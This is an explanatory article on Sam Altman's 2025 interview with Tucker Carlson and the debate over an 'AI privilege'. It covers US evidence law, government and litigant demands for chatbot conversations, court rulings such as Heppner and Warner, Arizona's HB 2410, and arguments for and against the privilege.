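# Tucker Carlson's 2025 interview with Sam Altman on privacy, "AI privilege" and military use

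## What Carlson asked and what Altman answered

On 10 September 2025 the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson published an interview with Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Carlson is a former Fox News host who now has his own show and network. By July 2026 he was also planning a new political party, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *‘All I Have Is the Power to Talk and Be Heard’* (2026). ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time of the interview, according to a Pirate Wires commentary on it (2025). The two men spent much of the 56 minutes on God, Elon Musk, the death of a former OpenAI employee and where ChatGPT gets its moral views. They also discussed whether governments may use OpenAI's technology to kill people, whether governments can obtain what people type into it, and whether it will lead to compulsory biometrics,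 meaning identification by fingerprint, face or another bodily trait.

### The legal terms

Altman's main proposal depends on the difference between confidentiality and privilege, which he did not always distinguish. Confidentiality is a duty not to disclose information. Doctors owe it to their patients, and under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, they generally may not share a patient's details without permission. But a court order can usually override this duty. An evidentiary privilege is stronger because it prevents anyone from demanding certain communications or using them as evidence, even when they are relevant to the case. The best-known example is attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to obtain legal services from a lawyer. If a client tells her lawyer in private about a car crash, the other side cannot ordinarily make either of them repeat the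 conversation.

The demands mostly come as subpoenas or search warrants. A subpoena is a legal demand for records or testimony, and lawyers and officials can often issue one without a judge's prior approval. A judge must authorise a search warrant, which allows a search or seizure based on probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. Either may go to a chatbot's provider, the company that runs the service and may hold the record of the conversation.

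### Military use

About half an hour into the interview, after a long discussion of suicide, Carlson told Altman that he already faced a moral quandary: "will you allow governments to use your technology to kill people?" The wording is the same in the transcripts from The Singju Post (2025) and Scraps from the Loft's *The Altman-Carlson Interview*.

Altman first answered narrowly, saying that OpenAI would not build "killer attack drones". Carlson then asked whether the technology would be part of decisions that end in someone's death. Altman said that he did not know how people in the military used ChatGPT, but suspected that a lot of them asked it for advice. Carlson replied that some of that advice would pertain to killing. He brought up rifle makers, who have faced legal action over how their products are used, then set the law aside and asked whether Altman was morally comfortable with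 ChatGPT being used this way.

Altman answered that if he made rifles, he would spend a lot of time thinking about it, because much of a rifle's purpose is to kill. If he made kitchen knives, he would still understand that they would kill some people every year. He started to say what ChatGPT is "not," but broke off and said that people tell him it has saved lives. He said he was "totally aware" that soldiers were probably using it for advice about their jobs. "I don't know exactly how to feel about that," he said, adding that he liked the military and was grateful to it.

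This did not quite answer Carlson's question. "Will you allow" is about permission, which is OpenAI's decision, but Altman talked about individual soldiers asking ChatGPT things, which they may do without his deciding anything. The kitchen knife comparison also understates OpenAI's control. A knife maker loses all control over the knife once it leaves the shop, whereas the provider of an online service can write rules for its customers and cut off those who break them. Neither man brought up OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon. Still, Altman did not claim to be comfortable, and his uncertainty seems to have been real.

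Carlson complained that Altman seemed "totally unbothered" by these decisions and said he wanted to see some anguish. This complaint, rather than the question about killing, prompted the most quoted line of the interview, in which Altman said he had not had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched. When Carlson asked for specifics, Altman returned to the subject of suicide. He estimated that about 15,000 people a week take their own lives and that, if a tenth of the world talks to ChatGPT, some 1,500 of them may have talked to it beforehand.

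### Government access and the AI privilege

Carlson and Altman then argued about assisted suicide again. Carlson warned that a society that accepts a government killing its own citizens can talk itself into very dark places, and that with AI it could do so "in about 10 minutes". He said everybody outside the building feared that AI would become a "means of totalitarian control", and asked Altman whether he worried about that.

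Altman named a law he wanted, without answering yes or no. "If I could get one piece of policy passed right now" on AI, he said, it would be a concept of "AI privilege". As he described it, the government cannot get what people tell a doctor about their health or a lawyer about their legal problems, because society has decided that it has an interest in keeping that information privileged. He wanted the same rule when people take such matters to an AI, and said the government owes its citizens the level of protection they would have with "the human version of this". He also said that a subpoena cannot reach what a patient tells a doctor, so he was asking for privilege in the strict sense and not just confidentiality. His account of existing law was considerably simpler than the law itself.

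Both transcripts garble an aside at this point. The Singju Post has Altman calling the idea "intentional with some of the other things" they had discussed, and Scraps from the Loft has "intention with", but he almost certainly said "in tension with". Earlier in the hour he had told Carlson that it would be "very reasonable" for OpenAI to call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach the parents. He had acknowledged that this would be a change, because user privacy is important. On the corrected reading, Altman proposed the privilege while admitting that it conflicts with his inclination to have OpenAI break a user's privacy in an emergency.

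Carlson then asked whether, without such a law, federal or state authorities could come to OpenAI and ask what a given person had been typing. "Right now. They could. Yeah," Altman said. He said OpenAI had an obligation to keep users' information private "except when the government comes calling", which was why it was pushing for a change. He added that he had just been in Washington to argue for it and felt optimistic.

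Altman was less sure about the sale of data. He said OpenAI's privacy policy barred it from selling the information, and he did not think a sale would be legal. When Carlson asked whether he thought so or knew, Altman said there were probably edge cases but that the laws on this were good on the whole. Carlson summed up that everything stays with OpenAI and never goes to anybody else for any reason "except under subpoena". Altman said that was his understanding, but added, "I will double check and follow up with you after." Carlson called it a core question and then moved on to copyright, and the episode ends without an answer.

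### Biometrics, and what each man believed

The last exchange returned to privacy. Carlson argued that AI imitates voices and faces so well that people will have to prove who they are with biometrics, which will eliminate privacy for everyone. Altman disagreed that biometrics would be necessary. He said nobody should need them to use ChatGPT, which ought to work from any computer. To guard against fraud, he expected people to stop trusting convincing media by default, families to agree on code words, and heads of state to sign urgent messages cryptographically so that anyone could check where they came from. Carlson objected that most people are trying to buy things online, not waiting for a president to announce a war, and that airports already use biometrics. Altman said he really hoped biometrics would not become mandatory for flying or banking. He might prefer a fingerprint scan for his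 Bitcoin wallet to giving a bank all his information, he said, "but that should be a decision for me".

Altman said he preferred some "privacy preserving" biometrics to the mass collection of personal data. He objected to compulsory use, not to the technology. Neither he nor Carlson mentioned that Altman has an interest in biometrics as a co-founder of Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, which scans people's irises to verify that they are human.

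Carlson never set out his view in one piece, but taken together his points make a serious argument. A private company holds what millions of people confide to it. It also influences what they think is right, because they ask ChatGPT the kind of question that Carlson takes to his closest friends, his wife and God. He called this influence "stealthy", since users cannot easily see what the system stands for, and he wanted OpenAI to publish its moral commitments as plainly as a church publishes a catechism. Altman replied that OpenAI already does so in its model spec, a long document on how its models should behave. The last part of the argument is that the state can gain access to the records and affect how ChatGPT influences people. Altman conceded outright that the state can gain access to the records. He came close to conceding the rest when he said that OpenAI respects the laws of different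 societies, and that where the law requires doctors to present assisted death as an option, he could imagine ChatGPT presenting it too. A government could then, to some degree, change what ChatGPT tells its citizens by changing the law.

Altman told Carlson that he used to worry a lot that AI would concentrate power in a handful of people or companies. He now saw "a huge up leveling", with billions of people becoming more capable at once, though he granted that the trajectory could shift again. If he is right, users gain power, and the law's job is to keep the state from taking it back by reading their conversations with AI. In a later conversation with the podcaster David Senra, reported by SiliconANGLE, Altman said that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future".

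However, the privilege addresses little of the worry about totalitarian control. It would limit what a government can demand from OpenAI's files, but the company would still hold those files, and a government could still run its own AI systems to watch people. Carlson did not press either point. He said "Right" while Altman was explaining the proposal, but never said whether he supported it.

### Where the phrase came from

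Altman had been using the term "AI privilege" for more than a year, each time in response to a different threat. In July 2024 he and the media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington spoke to *The Atlantic* about Thrive AI Health, a venture that was to give people an AI health coach, possibly through workplace software. In *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith*, the journalist Charlie Warzel recounted asking what would happen if a company stored the health data improperly or used it against its employees. Altman answered that maybe society would decide there is "some version of AI privilege". Altchek's *Sam Altman says society may decide we need AI-client privilege* quoted him as adding that there was no such concept for talking to an AI, "but maybe there should be". Privilege is a rule of evidence, however, and would do little to stop an employer from misusing data.

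The phrase came up again in June 2025, after a court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats, including deleted ones, for a copyright suit brought by *The New York Times*. In posts on X reproduced by VentureBeat (2025), Altman wrote that the order "really accelerates the need to have the conversation" about AI privilege, and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In a follow-up reproduced in the blogger Jared White's scornful essay *The “AI Privilege” Delusion* (2025), he wondered whether spousal privilege was a better analogy, but with Carlson he returned to the comparison with doctors and lawyers. Spousal privilege would have been a different idea, since it protects a relationship rather than the seeking of professional help.

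In July 2025 Altman took the proposal to the comedian Theo Von's podcast. He said that young people especially use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, and that if there is then a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that" (Metacast, *#599*, 2025). He called this "very screwed up". Von said he held back from using such tools because he did not know who would end up with his information. Altman also said that he was "very afraid" of governments answering powerful AI with more surveillance, and that he would trade some privacy for collective safety but governments historically take that "way too far". His remarks on lawsuits and surveillance are nearly forty minutes apart by the timestamps in *Sam Altman’s Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025), and he did not connect them.

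In September, when Carlson asked about totalitarian control, Altman presented AI privilege as a way to protect citizens from their government. He had previously discussed it in terms of employers and lawsuits. He now ranked it above every other AI policy he might want. Carlson probably influenced this change of emphasis, but it lasted beyond the interview, and Altman repeated the call for privilege in an OpenAI blog post six days later.

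### Reception

Hardly any of this made the news. The part that spread was about Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of violating copyright law and who died in November 2024. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. Carlson told Altman that it was murder, and Musk said the same on X the next day. Fortune (2025) pointed out that this contradicted the authorities' findings. Gizmodo's *Tucker Carlson and Sam Altman Get Dark* covered Balaji, Musk and God, but not privilege or the military.

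The interview then turned to Altman's sleep. Roytburg's (2025) report, *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*, focuses on the remark in its title and on suicide. It notes that calling the authorities about a minor would conflict with user privacy, but omits the AI privilege Altman had proposed. Lee's (2025) Bloomberg column, *The Many Problems Keeping Sam Altman Awake at Night*, also opens with the remark.

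Commentators who focused on neither AI privilege nor military use mostly wrote about moral authority. Pirate Wires treated the Balaji section as an entertaining sidebar to a better argument over how far ChatGPT should follow Christian or Western principles, and its writer went back and forth on whom to root for. Huffington, who was with Altman when he tried out the phrase "AI privilege" in 2024, wrote about ChatGPT's moral foundations in Thrive Global's *Before We Align AI, We Need to Re-Align Ourselves*. The one direct criticism of Altman's answer on military use came in the unsigned introduction to the Scraps from the Loft transcript, which called his distance from the subject "almost clinical".

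On 16 November 2025, Carlson's network reissued the interview segment on ChatGPT's moral framework under the title *Sam Altman’s Dystopian Vision to Replace God With AI* (2025).

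## Who can obtain chatbot conversations under US law

Altman began his case for AI privilege by claiming that, under existing law, the government cannot get what people tell their doctors and lawyers. He was mostly right about lawyers but mostly wrong about doctors, at least in the federal courts.

### Lawyers, therapists and doctors

Attorney-client privilege applies only if the conversation with the lawyer was for legal advice and stayed confidential. It covers the conversation but not the facts, so the other side can still ask the client in the car-crash case, under oath, whether she ran the red light. She can lose the privilege by telling a friend what the lawyer advised, and it doesn't apply if she was asking for help committing a crime or fraud.

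The Supreme Court first recognised a federal privilege for psychotherapy in 1996, in Jaffee v. Redmond. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer, had received counselling from a licensed clinical social worker after shooting and killing a man. The man's family sued and sought the social worker's notes. The Court ruled that the notes were protected because confidential conversations with a licensed psychotherapist during diagnosis or treatment are privileged. It reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that the privilege deprives courts of little evidence because patients who feared disclosure would not make damaging admissions to their therapists. In a footnote, it suggested that the privilege might have to give way if only disclosure could avert a serious threat of harm.

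Federal courts have generally declined to create a common-law privilege for conversations between ordinary doctors and their patients, so a federal prosecutor can call a defendant's physician as a witness. Most states have created one by statute, with many exceptions, and federal courts apply the state's rule when they decide claims under state law.

HIPAA's confidentiality rules do not fully shield medical records from legal demands. Besides obeying court orders, a hospital may answer a lawyer's subpoena that no judge has approved if the lawyer shows a reasonable effort to notify the patient or to obtain a protective order, which limits what the parties may do with the records. Police can use a warrant or a grand-jury subpoena. A subpoena can therefore sometimes be used to obtain what a patient tells a doctor. HIPAA also binds only health-care providers, insurers and the firms that work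 for them, so even its limited protection does not normally cover a person who describes symptoms to the consumer version of ChatGPT.

A February 2026 order protected a woman's ChatGPT use more than her therapy records, the reverse of what Altman's comparison would suggest. Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Gilbarco wanted both her medical records and her ChatGPT material. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) ordered her to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor, but refused to let the company see how she had used ChatGPT. The order to release the medical records is less surprising given that Warner said she had already signed such releases for her former lawyer, and that people who sue over their own health often give up the privilege that covers it.

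### What officials can demand from OpenAI

Altman was right that officials can obtain a user's messages from OpenAI, but he did not mention that they generally need a warrant.

The main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which requires stronger legal justification for access to more revealing data. Officials can use a subpoena to get basic subscriber information: name, address, payment details, session times and network addresses. For other records that do not disclose what anyone wrote, they need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. They need a warrant for content. The Act's text still allows them to get some content without one, but in United States v. Warshak (2010) a federal appeals court held this unconstitutional for email. Congress wrote the Act for email and remote storage, and the courts have not settled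 how it applies to chatbot conversations.

OpenAI acts as though it does apply. In its policy for government requests, in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2025) requires at least a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant or its equivalent for content. It promises to notify the user before disclosure unless the law forbids it, with exceptions for emergencies and compromised accounts. On request, it will preserve an account's data for 90 days while officials seek legal process, and for another 90 if they ask again. It may also disclose data without legal process if it believes in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Officials can therefore use a subpoena to learn whose account it is, but not what the owner wrote, so Carlson's phrase "except under subpoena" made the state's access to chats sound easier than it is.

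Government requests to OpenAI for content are few but growing fast. OpenAI reported 13 in the second half of 2024 and 75 a year later. The latest count, on its *Trust & transparency* page, is 146 for the first half of 2026.

| Requests received | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

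Requests for content and for other data have both risen about elevenfold in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests. It did so for 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, so police read very few ChatGPT users' chats this way.

National security demands are harder for the public to see. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports that the government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to request content and other data, and National Security Letters to request limited information about a user's identity. Anthropic publishes figures on these demands once a year, after a further year's delay. The public therefore learns about them after other demands, even though they would probably matter most to anyone who shares Carlson's fear of totalitarian control.

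*ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) dates the first known federal warrant to OpenAI to the autumn of 2025, when one from a dark-web investigation in Maine became public. It sought a single user's ChatGPT history. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre at Stanford Law School, was more worried about the "reverse prompt warrants" that might follow, which seek to identify whoever typed particular words. A broad one could cover everybody who asked a chatbot about a certain poison or address. The Maine warrant was narrower, but Stanford CIS asked whether prosecutors would seek out a judge willing to sign a broad one. OpenAI's policy offers some protection because it requires requests to identify the account unambiguously, but it does not bind a court.

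The Constitution may give users more protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people who give information to a company have often lost their Fourth Amendment protection against a government search for it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court limited that doctrine in Chatrie v. United States, ruling six to three that obtaining phone-location data held by Google was a search. It rejected the argument that people give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Suarez and Mieczkowski think the reasoning carries over to chat logs, which are even more like a diary. They also warn that Chatrie is a location case and that a lawyer would need Warshak to protect the content of a prompt. Neither the Supreme Court nor most appeals courts have ruled on prompts. Even if courts fully accepted the argument, officials could still obtain conversations with a warrant, whereas a privilege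 would keep those conversations out of evidence even then.

### The New York Times case

Private litigants have won access to far more chats than the police are known to have obtained. *The New York Times* and other newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. According to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, issued a preservation order in May 2025 and refused to narrow it days later. This order prompted Altman's posts in June. OpenAI took the dispute to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and lost again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT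 to infringe copyright.

The order was still in force when Carlson published the interview, so OpenAI was storing chats that people thought they had deleted. The general duty ended soon afterwards, as of 26 September, under the agreed order in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). But OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the output of accounts linked to websites listed by the newspapers.

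The next dispute was over whether OpenAI had to give chats to the newspapers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the newspapers had asked for 120 million and OpenAI had offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later argued that the court had to choose the least burdensome method, such as having OpenAI search the sample and produce only the relevant chats. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026. He held that she had adequately weighed users' privacy, given the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) adds that OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secret wiretaps. Stein found the comparison weak because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their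 words voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI held them lawfully.

Even with these safeguards, removing names does not always make a chat anonymous, because people tell chatbots a lot about their own lives. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding its ability to search them, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

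### Chats as evidence against the person who typed them

Investigators can sometimes obtain chatbot conversations without asking the provider. In November 2025 FBI agents arrested Bradley Heppner, a former executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. They also searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. After receiving a grand-jury subpoena, Heppner had used Claude, without any suggestion from his lawyers, to write reports on the defence he might offer. He then gave the reports to his lawyers, who argued that they were privileged.

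In *United States v. Heppner*, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege in what seemed to be the first US ruling of its kind (Rakoff, 2026). He found that the documents failed at least two of the conditions for privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, which alone defeated the claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic stated in its privacy policy that it collected what users typed, trained its models on it and might disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff called the remaining condition, that the purpose be legal advice, "perhaps" a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude to talk to them, but Rakoff held that the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by giving them to his lawyers afterwards.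 If he had typed in information from his lawyers, he had waived privilege for that information too.

Heppner's lawyers also invoked the work-product doctrine, which limits an opponent's access to material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument too, because the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking and Heppner had acted on his own initiative.

"Had counsel directed Heppner to use Claude," the judge wrote, Claude "might arguably" have counted as the lawyer's agent. Courts already treat an accountant this way when a lawyer brings one in to help understand a client's finances. The remark did not affect the ruling, since no lawyer had directed Heppner, but it gives defence lawyers a reason to tell clients when and how to use a chatbot. It does not help people who cannot afford a lawyer.

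Other judges have ruled in favor of such people. On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, Patti signed the order in Michigan protecting Warner's use of ChatGPT. The federal rule on civil evidence protects material that a party prepares for litigation, known as work product, with or without a lawyer. Patti also relied on the fact that this protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. Telling almost any outsider can end the privilege, but work product loses its protection only if it goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one. He held that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and that ChatGPT was neither an opponent nor a likely route to one.

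Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, reached the same result in Colorado for Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer for discrimination. She distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal, and so outside the civil rule, and because Heppner had acted apart from his lawyer, whereas a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. She also disagreed with Rakoff more directly, finding it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy when using an AI tool, even when a company collects what one types. However, Morgan had to name the AI tool he had used with V2X's confidential documents and could not put any more of them into mainstream chatbots.

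In June, the same reasoning stopped a demand to OpenAI itself. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, followed Morgan rather than Heppner and quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for the prompts and outputs of John Recchio, a defendant representing himself in a New York business dispute. The plaintiffs intend to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). The day before Fischer's ruling, a Texas Business Court judge also protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations as work product (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). Since April, OpenAI (2026) has had a published procedure for civil subpoenas, under which it notifies users before disclosure where that is legally possible and appropriate.

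These wins do not amount to an AI privilege. They come from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges, and they protect only material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. They would not protect the conversations Altman was talking about, in which a person asks ChatGPT about a lump, a drinking problem or a failing marriage without preparing for litigation.

Prosecutors, meanwhile, still have the advantage. Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, was facing trial for allegedly defrauding its investors when the government sought his ChatGPT records from OpenAI. His lawyers moved to quash the demand on 15 June 2026, arguing that it was too broad and would expose privileged work product and what he had discussed with them. The judge, Lorna Schofield, told OpenAI not to respond until she had decided (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI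 Subpoena Citing Privilege*). Lee calls the demand a subpoena, but Schofield's order called it a warrant, which OpenAI's policy requires for content.

Kim lost the motion later that month. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, Schofield declined to decide whether the search would include privileged material, but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later. She therefore left open the question that Rakoff had answered. That may make little difference to Kim, because he would have to make his claims after OpenAI had been told to hand over the records.

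### Disclosure without a subpoena

Altman's last claim, his understanding that chats leave OpenAI only under subpoena, is the weakest. It contradicts OpenAI's policy on emergencies and its privacy policy, which has long listed service providers and affiliates among those who may receive personal data. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the clause on legal disclosure lets OpenAI share user information without explicit consent when legal obligations or safety require it. Altman also gave an assurance that OpenAI is not allowed to sell what people tell it, but this would not stop the company from disclosing the data in other ways.

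A ChatGPT user sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, alleging that it had wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. By August 2026 OpenAI was arguing that she had consented to terms under which information about her use of ChatGPT, including prompts, "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). This defence does not establish that OpenAI sent her queries to anyone, because a defendant can argue consent without admitting the act. But it is hard to reconcile with what Altman told Carlson, since he did not think such disclosures could happen.

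A second suit, a proposed class action filed by two users in September, alleges that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. It also alleges that OpenAI misled people about how private their chats are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Both suits matter for the privilege regardless of who wins. Rakoff held that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic had warned in its policy that it might share his words. Prosecutors could use OpenAI's consent argument in the same way against a ChatGPT user, by saying the user had agreed that others might see the conversation. OpenAI's defense therefore weakens its users' claim to the confidentiality that Altman wants the law to protect.

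## The arguments for and against an AI privilege

On 16 September 2025, six days after the interview, OpenAI published Altman's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. Altman (2025) repeated the comparison with doctors and lawyers and said that OpenAI was advocating similar legal protection for conversations with AI to policymakers. He also listed exceptions, which he had not done with Carlson. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and human reviewers might then read chats involving threats to someone's life, plans to harm others, or harm on the scale of a massive cyberattack. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

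Altman's exceptions determine when OpenAI may read a chat or call for help. He likened them to the exceptions in existing privileges, but those determine when a court may hear privileged evidence. He did not say whether a prosecutor could use the chat after OpenAI had read it or called for help.

### Candour and cost

The traditional argument for a privilege is that people who fear disclosure will not speak frankly. The Supreme Court accepted this argument for psychotherapy in *Jaffee*. The historian Nils Gilman extended it to chatbots in a *New York Times* op-ed, which Simple Justice's *Chatbot, The Snitch* (2025) discusses and DT Next's *Chatbot confessions* reprints. He wrote that many people turn to AI because they have no safe and affordable person to talk to, and that they will censor themselves if the government can treat what they type as a confession.

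Gilman's example was Jonathan Rinderknecht. Federal prosecutors accused him of starting a blaze that later became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, and he pleaded not guilty. Rinderknecht had asked ChatGPT about fault for a fire started by a cigarette, and told it how "amazing" it had felt to burn a Bible. Gilman would protect the remark about the Bible but not the cigarette question, which he compared to an internet search. This is nearly the reverse of Altman's proposal, since a person might well take a question about fault to a lawyer.

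The fear of disclosure has some basis. In *ChatGPT como testigo*, Racovsky (2026) reports that *The Washington Post* found at least 12 US cases in two years that involved chatbot histories. That is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, though the count covers only the cases the newspaper identified.

People who can't afford a lawyer have the most to lose without an AI privilege. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, by law professors Roth and Wexler, describes San Francisco public defenders so overburdened that they risked jail for contempt rather than take new cases, and people facing minor charges with no lawyer at all. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to plan a cross-examination can generally keep the exchange from the prosecution, but if a defendant without a lawyer does the same, the prosecution may read his strategy before trial.

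### Arizona's House Bill 2410

Arizona's House of Representatives passed *House Bill 2410* (2026), which would create an AI privilege, by 53 votes to 4 on 23 February 2026. The bill's single operative sentence would make a person's communication with an AI privileged if it would have been privileged had the person sought the advice from a human professional.

Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, a Republican and a lawyer, told a House committee that good medical or legal advice depends on people laying out all the facts, "including things that they might have done wrong" (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*). According to AZ AI Agenda's *The AI committee keeps its cool*, he also spoke of teenagers who talk to AI as they might once have talked to a therapist, and said that many such chats were an "open book" to anyone who might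 later sue them.

The Senate's Judiciary Committee held the bill on 11 March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June. No other state appears to have had a closely similar bill.

The bill does not define artificial intelligence, create any exceptions or impose any duty on the provider. It also does not specify who may claim or waive the privilege. Kolodin wanted judges to work out such details, because case law develops faster than a part-time legislature can act. That is reasonable for unusual cases, but nearly every case will raise the question of whether a chat counts as confidential when the provider can read it.

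A state law would also have limited reach. *AI Conversations Feel Private. Could They Be Privileged?* (Ward, 2025) explains that federal courts apply state privileges in civil cases decided under state law, but not in federal prosecutions. HB 2410 would therefore not have helped Heppner or Rinderknecht, even if they had lived in Arizona.

### Robbins's case against

Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, sets out a full case for rejecting the idea. Robbins, who teaches law at American University, starts from the principle that the public has a right to everyone's evidence and that courts should rarely make exceptions. He finds four elements in the privileges they do recognise:

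- a trusting human relationship
- an enforceable duty of confidentiality on the person who receives the information
- communications made for the protected purpose
- a public interest strong enough to outweigh the lost evidence

In his view AI has none of them. A chatbot holds no licence, and nobody can discipline it. Its promise of privacy comes from terms of service, which the provider can change. People use chatbots for many purposes, so courts would have to work out afterwards, "at internet scale", which messages were requests for protected advice. There is also no evidence that a privilege is needed, since people already tell their secrets to services that have none.

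The lack of evidence is the most damaging objection, because Altman's own premise supports it. If people already confide in ChatGPT this freely, a privilege would deprive courts of evidence without making users much more candid. Supporters can reply that users will confide less as they learn of cases like Heppner's. Theo Von told Altman that he already holds back, but one person's account is weak evidence. Supporters can also argue from dignity, which doesn't depend on how users behave. Roth and Wexler describe this justification for attorney-client privilege: it preserves the dignity of people in legal trouble by letting them talk safely to at least one person who is on their side. Whether the argument extends to a company's chatbot is debatable, because the chatbot may not be able to be on a user's side.

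Robbins is less convincing on the need for a human bound by duties. He counts spouses among those who owe secrecy, but courts protect marital conversations even though no licensing board disciplines a spouse who reveals them. A legislature could also impose a duty on OpenAI, which a court can punish even though it cannot punish ChatGPT. The absence of any such duty is a good reason to object to HB 2410, but not to every AI privilege.

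Robbins also asks why a confession typed into a chatbot should get more protection than the same words in a diary, which a court can demand. Gilman answers that a chatbot responds and draws people out, as a good therapist does. That argument is stronger for someone seeking advice than for someone venting, and Rinderknecht's remark about the Bible looks a lot like a diary entry. Robbins also worries that people could pass awkward material through a chatbot just to claim that it was privileged.

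He instead wants confidentiality by statute, aimed at uses such as mental-health support, where people predictably reveal a lot. Providers would have to collect less data, delete it sooner, undergo independent audits, and get users' agreement before training on sensitive chats. Courts could still order disclosure, but under a judge's supervision and with tools such as redaction. Unlike a privilege alone, this would protect users from the company itself. It would not give them the protection Altman wants, because a judge could still decide that a chat was needed for a case.

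### What existing law may already protect

Roth and Wexler think both sides have overlooked existing law. Robbins and Rakoff assume that attorney-client privilege covers a conversation with a non-lawyer only if a lawyer is directing it. Roth and Wexler argue that courts have long asked instead whether the conversation was necessary for the client to get legal services. In the leading case, United States v. Kovel, which concerned an accountant, the court asked whether the outsider's help was "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the client's consultation with the lawyer. It did not matter who had chosen the helper, so a client could bring her own interpreter.

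Under this test, a woman who uses ChatGPT to organise her papers before seeing her lawyer, or to put a confused story into terms the lawyer can use, might keep the chat privileged. She could not count on the privilege every time she wanted a second opinion on her lawyer's advice. Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, but Roth and Wexler doubt that a provider's use of chats for training should destroy confidentiality. The law requires clients to take reasonable steps to keep a secret, but they don't have to study a service's technical fine print.

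They argue convincingly that Rakoff dismissed Heppner's claim too quickly, although they concede that Heppner might have lost anyway. Some courts also apply a stricter test than Kovel's. One federal appeals court requires the outsider to be "nearly indispensable or serve some specialized purpose", so a client who used ChatGPT merely for convenience would fail.

Their argument would also protect far fewer people than Altman's proposal. The necessity test helps only those who have a lawyer or are preparing to see one, and work-product protection still leaves out medical questions and anyone whose risk of a lawsuit or prosecution is only speculative.

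### Chats the provider cannot read

Encryption might provide some of the same protection as a legal privilege, because a company cannot disclose the contents of chats it cannot read. Barczentewicz's *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying that the company's long-term plans include client-side encryption, which would scramble messages on the user's device before sending them. Stuckey expected such features to keep chats "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI".

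The model still needs readable text to work on, so one solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that processes the text without letting the operator see it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out that copies may remain on the user's device, and that the provider may still see anything that leaves the sealed environment for account history, outside tools or human safety review. Encryption would not have protected Heppner, because the FBI seized his documents from his home.

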